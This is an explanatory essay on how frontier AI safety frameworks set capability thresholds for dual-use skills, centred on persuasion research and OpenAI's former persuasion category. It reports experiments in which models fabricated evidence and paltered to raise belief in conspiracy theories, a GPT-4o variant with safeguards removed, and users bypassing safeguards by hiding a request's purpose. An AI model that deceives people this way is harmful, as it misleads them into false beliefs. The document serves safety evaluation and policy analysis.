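# Setting risk thresholds for AI capabilities whose helpful and harmful uses are the same skill

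## What a capability threshold is, and why a test of skill does not show how the skill will be used

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models and what safeguards each level of danger requires. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, reports that twelve companies had one by December 2025. The early frameworks were voluntary, but European Union and Californian law increasingly require them, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes.

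Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold back release. One example is the point at which a model could help a science graduate make a biological weapon. Thresholds work well when greater ability clearly means greater danger. They are harder to apply to persuasion and finding software flaws, because the same skill can help or harm. A model that can talk people out of a false belief about vaccines can probably talk them into one, and a programmer has to find a flaw to fix it, just as an intruder has to find it to break in. A test that shows a model has improved at such a skill does not show who will use the skill or for what, so the score alone is a poor guide to how much harm will follow.

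### From threat scenario to residual risk

Frameworks differ in wording but tend to follow the same order. Biological weapons are the easiest example to understand because the companies agree most about them.

A developer begins with a threat scenario, an account of how a certain kind of person could use a model to do great harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two ways to develop these scenarios. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and ask how a model might contribute, or they may start from what models can do and ask how someone could misuse it. The most common scenarios in METR's comparison are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only two of the twelve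 companies, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, listed manipulation or persuasion.

The developer derives a capability threshold from the scenario. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets one threshold at the point where a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of threshold, High and Critical. Under this framework, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing a model that reaches High, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names Astra as the first model at the Critical level, for cybersecurity. By then, OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI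 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Evaluations test how close a model is to the threshold. Some give questions or laboratory problems to the model alone. Others measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the tools available without it. An uplift study might give one group the model and another only a search engine, then compare their work. Often the developer can conclude only that it cannot rule the danger out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) has conceded that ruling out that a model has reached its threshold for automated AI research takes assessments "more subjective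 than we would like".

A model at the threshold needs safeguards. For weapons risks, Anthropic relies partly on safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Some trusted users are exempt. Deployment controls like these leave the skill in the model and limit who can use it or for what. The alternative is capability suppression, which makes the model worse at the skill, for example by filtering its training data. Safeguards can also apply long before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, begins with sandboxes that contain models during research, followed by close monitoring of their use inside the company.

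The procedure ends with a judgement about residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses this risk and recommends whether to release the model, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish its reasoning, including whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The threshold itself contains no estimate of benefits, which are considered at the end of the procedure.

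### Ability and expected harm

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A risk threshold concerns how much expected harm people will tolerate, so it needs a probability and a severity: for instance, no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. (Those figures are only an illustration.)

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares capability thresholds and risk thresholds with two other options. A developer could set a limit on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but an imperfect proxy for danger. It could also define a scenario, such as a non-expert making a weapon, and assess how much the model contributes, though realistic and complete scenarios are hard to write. Risk thresholds are the most direct measure, but the forum considers them difficult to apply reliably because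 estimates of future harm are so uncertain. It settles on capability thresholds as a compromise because they are easier to measure than risk and a better proxy for it than computing power.

A proxy needs an argument that connects it to what it stands for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of people to be killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The review gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance.

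Companies agree most on the threshold for biology, but it is still imprecise. A model crosses it if, compared with other available resources, it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significantly" has no settled meaning, and companies also use different baselines for the comparison. In May 2025, OpenAI's baseline was the tools of 2021, Anthropic's was the online resources of 2023, and Amazon's was whatever research and tools were publicly available. A fixed year keeps the standard constant, but it can become unrealistic as the world changes. A moving baseline allows what the forum calls "risk creep", in which each model adds a little to what earlier ones made possible and the total keeps growing, even though no single addition crosses the threshold.

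A threshold may describe what a model can do alone or what a particular attacker can do with it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that companies often fail to specify which they are assessing. A novice and an expert may get very different results from the same system.

### Skills that serve both ends

The biological threshold at least names a harmful act. The tests behind it mostly measure component skills, since nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon. Some of those skills have hardly any peaceful use. The Frontier Model Forum's list of abilities to look for includes help with releasing biological weapons, and a model that gets better at that is more dangerous. But the list also includes expert-level scientific reasoning, troubleshooting of protocols and autonomous biological research, all of which a company developing medicines would want.

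A direction-neutral capability is a skill that can be used for both helpful and harmful ends, so a test of the skill does not show which end it will serve. Neutrality is a matter of degree. Persuasion is almost entirely neutral, while knowing how to disperse a pathogen is barely neutral because its uses are mostly harmful.

Persuasion is a more complicated case because many philosophers hold that some ways of changing a person's mind are wrong in themselves. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) draws on this work to separate rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's capacity to decide for themselves.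 The paper quotes a 2019 definition by Daniel Susser and colleagues of manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how someone makes decisions. It takes its moral claim from the philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote in 2022 that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act, although other considerations can outweigh it.

Persuasion can therefore do harm through its process or its outcome, and either can be harmful without the other. For example, an AI system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. A client whose fitness coach shames them about their body might become fitter. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", since the same coach may also cite solid evidence that exercise improves health.

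The philosophers' distinction is about how influence works, but most tests record only whether a belief changed. In a typical trial of AI persuasion, people rate how strongly they hold a belief, read something the model wrote or talk to it, and then rate the belief again. The change measures efficacy, meaning how far the model moves people when it tries to. A ten-point shift looks the same whether the model offered good evidence or played on someone's fears, and whether the new belief is true or false. Google DeepMind's later measures also count how often a model tries to manipulate, which gives some information about how it influences people. But that count would still miss an honest argument that leads someone to do something terrible.

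### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much a skill score leaves out. Suppose 10,000 people each want to persuade someone of something, 9,900 of them for good ends and 100 for bad ones. Each has a 10% chance of success, and a new model raises that chance to 30%. Each success for a good end produces 1 unit of benefit, and each success for a bad end does 50 units of harm.

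The good users get 0.2 × 9,900 = 1,980 extra successes, worth 1,980 units. The bad users get 0.2 × 100 = 20 extra successes, which cost 1,000 units. The model does 980 units of net good. The other two rows of this table change only things that the test did not measure:

| Good users | Bad users | Harm per bad success | Added benefit | Added harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 100 | 50 | 1,980 | 1,000 | +980 |
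| 9,900 | 100 | 500 | 1,980 | 10,000 | −8,020 |
| 9,700 | 300 | 50 | 1,940 | 3,000 | −1,060 |

An evaluator would report the same result in every row, a rise from 10% to 30%. To put it generally, let *g* be the gain in the chance of success, *G* and *B* the numbers of good and bad users, *b* the benefit of a good success and *h* the harm of a bad one. Then

net effect = *g* × (*G* × *b* − *B* × *h*).

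The test measures *g*, which multiplies the rest, so it affects the size of the total but not whether the total is positive or negative. The sign depends on whether *h*/*b* is larger than *G*/*B*. With 99 good users for every bad one, the model does net harm once the harm from a bad success is more than 99 times the benefit from a good one.

This may be part of why companies found it easiest to agree about biology. If a single success could kill thousands of people, *h* is so large that the total is negative for almost any plausible number of attackers, so companies can set a threshold without counting users. They can't do this for persuasion, where there are an enormous number of successes and most matter little either way.

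Suppose a deployment control blocks 90% of the bad users and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones, and that anyone it blocks goes back to a 10% chance. In the first row, the benefit falls from 1,980 to 1,881 and the harm from 1,000 to 100, for a net effect of +1,781. The net effect is +881 in the second row and +1,543 in the third. Suppression removes the gain for everybody, so its net effect is zero in all three rows. That is much better than the second row's −8,020 without a safeguard, but the control does better in every row.

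A control that lets through a share *k* of good users and a share *l* of bad users beats suppression only while *h*/*b* is below (*k*/*l*) × (*G*/*B*). In the first two rows, that limit is 9.5 × 99, or about 940. If a bad success did 1,000 units of harm, the two that get past the control would do 2,000 units of harm, more than the good users gain, so removing the skill would be better. The limit also drops quickly as the control lets more bad users through, and would be about 190 if half of them got past it.

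The example favors both options by assuming that suppression works completely and damages nothing else in the model, and that the control's block rate does not fall when people try to get around it. It also treats each success as independent of the others, which is wrong for software because an attacker can no longer use a flaw on a system once a defender has patched it there.

### Could a test measure harmful uplift separately?

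The most questionable assumption in the example is that the model helps good and bad users equally. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that results on benign tasks do not readily carry over to malicious ones. Unlike benign users, who can work openly and use systems as designed, malicious users have to hide their methods and find weaknesses in systems. Safety also depends on the most that a determined attacker could gain, which may be far from a typical user's average gain. They want evaluators to directly measure harmful capability uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

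This position paper reports no experiment comparing the two kinds of task. If its argument is right, though, *g* splits into two numbers, which can change the answer. Suppose the model raises bad users' chances only from 10% to 15%. In the third row of the table, the added harm falls to 750, well below the benefit of 1,940, and the net effect becomes positive. In the second row, the harm is still 2,500, more than the benefit of 1,980. Measuring the two gains separately would therefore be worthwhile, but an evaluator would still need to know how many bad users there are and how much damage each could do, and a trial with volunteers cannot supply either figure.

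Vaccaro and colleagues say a good test would, at a minimum, compare people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-only condition shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. The main result, *U*, is performance with the model divided by performance without it. In the invented example, *U* is 3. Ratios are convenient for comparing different tasks, but they don't show the starting point, since a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 also gives 3. If people could not do the task at all without the model, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that calls for the highest level of scrutiny.

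The test would also have to be large enough to catch a real danger. They recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, for example a ratio of 5. To demonstrate safety, researchers would have to show that the effect falls within limits they had set in advance. A result of "no significant difference" would not count as evidence of safety. Past work falls far short of this standard. Of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate, four give no sample size and three had between 8 and 25 participants per group. The ratios they list run from 0.94 to 2.5. Eight of the evaluations concern biological, chemical or similar weapons, one concerns cybersecurity, and none concerns persuasion.

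Choosing the task is the hardest part. Researchers cannot ethically run the dangerous task, so they need a proxy, a safe task that resembles it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity, required expertise and detectability, then using the scores to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would trust a proxy only after it had predicted performance on similar tasks. In the paper's worked example, the proxy is designing a protocol to synthesise a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. The calculation gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid, but it uses assumed values.

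The protein example exposes a difficulty: the proxy is itself a benign task, so the method still depends on some results carrying over from benign work to malicious work. Vaccaro and colleagues could reply that they would check this transfer instead of assuming it. But the check in their appendix also involves measuring uplift on the target task, which is the experiment the proxy was meant to avoid.

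Helpful and harmful uses are easier to measure separately for persuasion. Researchers can ask the same model to argue for a true claim with one group of people and for a false claim with another, then correct the false belief. They can then measure how persuasive the model is in each case, at least for beliefs where a temporary mistake does little damage. Several teams have run trials like this.

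## Experiments in which AI persuades people towards true and false beliefs

The best-known of these trials, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), tested AI persuasion only in the helpful direction. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. They rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to a conversation in which the model was instructed to argue against the theory and answer their evidence. The others talked with the model about something unrelated. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

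In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who heard the counter-arguments than in the control group. The difference in the second was 12.3 points. About 27% of the treatment group in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rise in belief. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who rated the theory as extremely important to them.

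Those exact figures predate a correction. In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the article, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. It explains that the published analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the manuscript described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the original article, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

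Later trials, several by the same researchers, extended the finding to other beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A chatbot that fact-checked their claims reduced their confidence, most of all among the firmest believers. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports a similar result for 1,224 people, who either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or were in a control condition. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a trial of the method with 789 people in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reported that chatbots can counter such theories while they are still emerging.

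One explanation for these results is that the chatbot persuaded people because it was right. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims in the 2024 experiments as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. If people were persuaded because the claims were true, AI persuasion would work better for true beliefs than for false ones, and a more persuasive model would be mostly beneficial. But the model argued only for the true side, so these experiments could not show how well it would have persuaded people of false beliefs.

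### The same model arguing for the conspiracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 American adults, that tested whether AI can persuade people towards conspiracy theories as well as away from them. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. Starting with undecided people made the comparison fairer, because believers and sceptics differ in many ways. The researchers then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

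The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, that researchers had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the model debunked it. The difference between these effects was small enough to be chance. The second experiment used GPT-4o as OpenAI supplied it, and the results were almost the same. The safeguards did little to prevent the model from promoting the theory, which it tried to do in 97% of the conversations where researchers asked it to.

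One participant in the second experiment started out 49% confident that the government uses chemtrails to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation rebutted the false claims.

The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models of the time. The table gives the average change in belief, in points, for every model except GPT-5.2, and the size of the promoting effect relative to the debunking effect.

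| Model | Rise when promoting | Fall when debunking | Rise divided by fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 1.13 |

Outside the accuracy row, neither direction has a consistent lead. The newer models changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o did, but the comparison isn't clean because they also wrote about twice as much per conversation and the samples differed. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 mostly didn't comply when the researchers told it to promote a theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief among those participants fell by 14 points.

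The averages don't show that large changes in belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon it. However, participants rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and more informative, and the model as less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because it affirmed an idea the participants already found partly credible.

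False beliefs were also easy to correct. In the first experiment, a follow-up conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people about 6 points less convinced than before the experiment. But the researchers had to correct everyone in the promotion group straight away, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The two-month result from 2024 applies only to debunking.

### What an instruction to be accurate does

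In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but the effect of promotion fell by roughly two-thirds. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because they had not preregistered this experiment separately.

In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, the model did not try to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which explains part of the drop. The rest came from weaker arguments. When the model did argue for the theory, it achieved only 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. Sixty-four percent of 11.9 points is about 7.6, so weaker arguments alone would account for a little over 4 of the roughly 7 points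 lost. The paper's discussion instead attributes most of the drop to the model's failure to comply.

Instructing the model to be accurate did not stop it from misleading people. The share of its supporting claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but belief in the theories still rose. The model misled people by paltering, which means choosing true statements that together give a false impression. For example, a model can mention a suspicious coincidence and leave out the dull explanation. Even in the most accurate quarter of the second experiment's conversations, which had no accuracy instruction, promoting the theories raised belief by 11.5 points. Checking claims one at a time will miss paltering. Detecting it requires examining the whole argument, which is closer to what Google DeepMind tried in a later study of 10,101 people.

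The newer models also give some reason to doubt that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive. When promoting conspiracies, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 88.6% of the time and Grok 4 did so 82.1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 40.7% of the time but raised belief at least as much as either. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

### Right and wrong answers for money

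Conspiracy theories are an unusual kind of belief, and people who rate them on a slider have no money at stake. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with quiz questions that paid participants for correct answers. In the first study, 888 participants took a ten-question quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers. Some quiz-takers worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and they paid the human persuaders for succeeding.

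Quiz-takers gave the answer Claude wanted on 88.6% of questions when it argued for the right one and on 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. This looks like a huge advantage for the truth, but people working alone already got 70.2% right, so many would have given the right answer anyway. The change in accuracy is a better guide:

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
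|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2 points) | 55.1% (−15.1 points) |
| Paid humans | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8 points) |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans for both true and false beliefs, and its lead was larger when it was deceiving people. For both Claude and the humans, the gains from truthful persuasion and the losses from deceptive persuasion were similar in size, which fits the idea that both use the same skill.

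The comparison changes, however, if the same figures are measured as shares of the answers that could be changed. People working alone got 29.8% of answers wrong, so a gain of 12.2 points amounts to correcting about 41% of the mistakes, while a loss of 15.1 points amounts to reversing about 22% of the right answers. By this measure, it was nearly twice as easy to move someone to the truth as away from it. The human persuaders show a similar gap (26% against 11%), so it probably has more to do with the quiz-takers than with AI. Many of the people who were wrong may have been guessing, which would make their answers easier to change.

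The truth gained a clearer advantage as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. Almost all of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers, where compliance fell by 1.6 points per question. After quiz-takers had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they complied with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People were learning that Claude could mislead them, and they had good reason to watch for this because the researchers had warned them that their partner's advice might not help. A second study, using the model DeepSeek v3, found a similar decline. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when truthful and lowered it by 17.5 when deceptive.

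Neither study followed up with participants after the quiz. Liu and colleagues looked for what made Claude persuasive, and the best candidate was its use of words expressing total certainty, such as "completely". They warn that this may be a proxy for another feature of its writing.

### More facts, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of what makes AI persuasive, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after a model argued for it in conversation. On average, their final agreement was 9.4 percentage points higher than that of a control group that had no such conversation. In a follow-up a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained,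 so political opinions drifted back much more than beliefs about conspiracies had in 2024.

The researchers varied several things that people had expected to matter:

| What changed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 points |
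| Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence | +2.3 points |
| Personalising the argument | +0.4 points |

The second and third rows concern post-training, the further training and tuning that developers do after a model has learned from a large body of text. For the third row, the team trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, then had the chatbot send the reply with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive it is, and an actor without much money could get close to the effect of a leading company's model.

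Personalisation mattered much less than public worry about it would suggest. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences through sympathetic questions, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Supplying a lot of information worked best. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) also examined the cause of the debunking effect, using eight versions of the conversation and 1,297 people. The effect persisted through most of the changes.

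Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was more persuasive than the August 2024 one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive choices they tested would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

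In this study, the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the source of the persuasion. When the team told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the team controlled for the total number of claims.

This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which instructing the model to be accurate removed most of its effect when it promoted conspiracy theories. A likely explanation is that the two studies asked models to defend different kinds of position. A model can make many true points for or against a tax or a housing policy without inventing any, but it has far fewer to make in favour of the claim that the Moon landing was faked. If persuasion depends on offering plausible factual claims, a rule against false ones weakens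 whichever side has fewer true ones.

Elections raise a further difficulty because fact-checkers can't rate a preference for a candidate as true or false. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates, before the 2024 US presidential election and around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, reposted by e-mc2.gr, reports that more than 5,800 people took part and another 500 discussed a local ballot measure in the US. The US election experiment had three rounds of messages (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*), and the model was instructed to be respectful and stick to facts.

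PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the shift in the US reached nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of it remained weeks later. That is small compared with the conspiracy results, but larger than the usual effect of a video advertisement. Persuasion also worked in Canada and Poland. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that arguments from fact again did better than talk about the candidates' personalities. The models had the same instruction to be truthful whichever side they supported, but they still made some inaccurate claims, and Lin and colleagues found more of these from models that supported right-wing candidates.

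### How far the two directions are one skill

The evidence supports the premise that helpful and harmful persuasion are the same skill when a model is free to make things up. The same model, with the same instructions apart from the conclusion to argue for, moved undecided people about equally far towards a conspiracy theory and away from it. Training or prompting that makes a model better at supplying plausible facts probably makes it more persuasive in both directions.

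With a rule against false claims, the skill is only partly neutral. In terms of the earlier invented example, if *g*₁ is the gain for good users and *g*₂ the gain for bad ones, the model does net harm once

*h*/*b* > (*g*₁/*g*₂) × (*G*/*B*).

In the accuracy experiment, debunking was 2.4 times as effective as promotion. With 99 good users for every bad one, a bad success would outweigh the good ones only if its harm were about 240 times the benefit of a good success, up from 99 times. This estimate crudely treats points of belief as chances of success. The higher threshold is an improvement, but *h* is so uncertain that a factor of 2.4 will often not settle whether the harm outweighs the benefit. A model that behaves as GPT-5.2 did would do much better, since *g*₂ would be negative and bad users' attempts at persuasion would backfire. However, that result came from a single set of instructions,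 and a determined user could try others or switch to another model.

The truth's advantage also depends on who controls the model. A company can build an accuracy rule into its chatbot, but someone running a downloaded model can leave it out. In the UK experiments, even a small downloadable model became as persuasive as a leading one.

Truthful persuasion can also serve harmful ends. An accuracy rule should hinder fraud, which usually requires the victim to believe something false. But a campaign may not need false claims to frighten a group of voters if it can use true but unrepresentative stories. For uses like that, persuasive skill still helps harmful ends about as much as good ones, even if the model follows the rule perfectly.

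A developer can measure the gap between a model's ability to persuade people towards true beliefs and towards false ones, as long as the model's normal safeguards are on during the test. The important difference between GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 was how each behaved when the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, and a test of debunking alone would miss it.

### What survey experiments leave out

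Everyone in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and most were paid for it. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because long conversations full of information were the most persuasive, and people may not choose to have long conversations about politics with an AI. Their participants averaged seven turns when two would have earned the fee, so the conversations were not a chore. But their situation was still very different from that of a person scrolling through a phone in the evening.

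Participants also had some warning. In the election experiments, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real political settings. The consent form for the 2026 conspiracy experiments said that some information might be inaccurate. A covert campaign would give no such warning, which could make it more effective. But real campaigns also have opponents, whereas participants in these trials heard from one persuader at a time.

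Because what people say they believe may differ from what they do, the fourth conspiracy experiment asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. The posts were hypothetical, since the researchers could not ethically have people publish conspiracy theories. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. Promoting the theory had much weaker effects. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, the share willing to post in support rose by less than 9 points, which could have been chance, and with Gemini 3 Pro there was no significant change. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they pass on than about what they privately believe. If that holds for real posts, false beliefs would spread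 less readily than the belief scores imply.

Ethical constraints will also limit evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers can test helpful persuasion on real behaviour, as Hou and colleagues (2025) did in a randomised trial of a chatbot for parents that aimed to increase HPV vaccination among girls in middle school. No ethics board would approve a trial of a chatbot that talks parents out of vaccinating their daughters, so evidence about harmful persuasion in ordinary life will have to come mostly from cases in which someone has already tried it.

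## OpenAI's persuasion category from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI wrote a threshold for persuasion before most of those experiments took place. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. In May 2026, it included a related risk, harmful manipulation, in a second document written to comply with new laws.

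### Four levels of strength

OpenAI's worry in 2023 was that AI would make persuasion cheap. Very persuasive content usually takes people a lot of work, such as a polished podcast or a campaigner's one-to-one conversation with a voter. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match:

| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
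|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Match typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with an ordinary person | A significant aid to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns, scams and targeted phishing |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
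| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief "against their natural interest" | A weapon for controlling nation states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI planned to score each model twice in every category, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. Limiting a release to trusted users counted as a safeguard, so a highly persuasive model might still have reached some customers.

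The score with safeguards was a weak basis for a release decision. In his 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that safeguards usually work when a tester just asks a dangerous question, but users can get around them. Getting around them is probably easier for persuasion than for weapons, because someone who wants propaganda can ask for a persuasive essay without saying what it is for.

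All four levels describe how strong an effect the model has, and the first three don't depend on what people come to believe. A model that matched a country-wide change agent would be at the high level whether people used it to promote vaccination or to start riots. OpenAI's reasons for the levels don't separate helpful from harmful persuasion either. Its examples for medium include both scams and get-out-the-vote campaigns, which most people consider good for democracy. The other categories were more specific about harm. The weapons levels name a harmful product, and OpenAI left finding software flaws out of the lowest cyber level because it considered exploiting them the real danger.

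The phrase "against their natural interest" mainly measures the strength of persuasion, since people are harder to persuade when they stand to lose. It is the only wording in the levels that suggests a distinction between helpful and harmful persuasion, and it is a poor guide to which influence is harmful. People can act against their own interest, in the ordinary sense, for good reasons, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger, and a campaign can lie to people to win their support for a policy that benefits them.

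### Tests on people and on other models

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report released with the model, describes separate studies of how well GPT-4o persuaded people by text and by voice. In the text study, participants gave their opinions on political topics after reading GPT-4o's articles, chatting with it, or reading articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it was more persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons.

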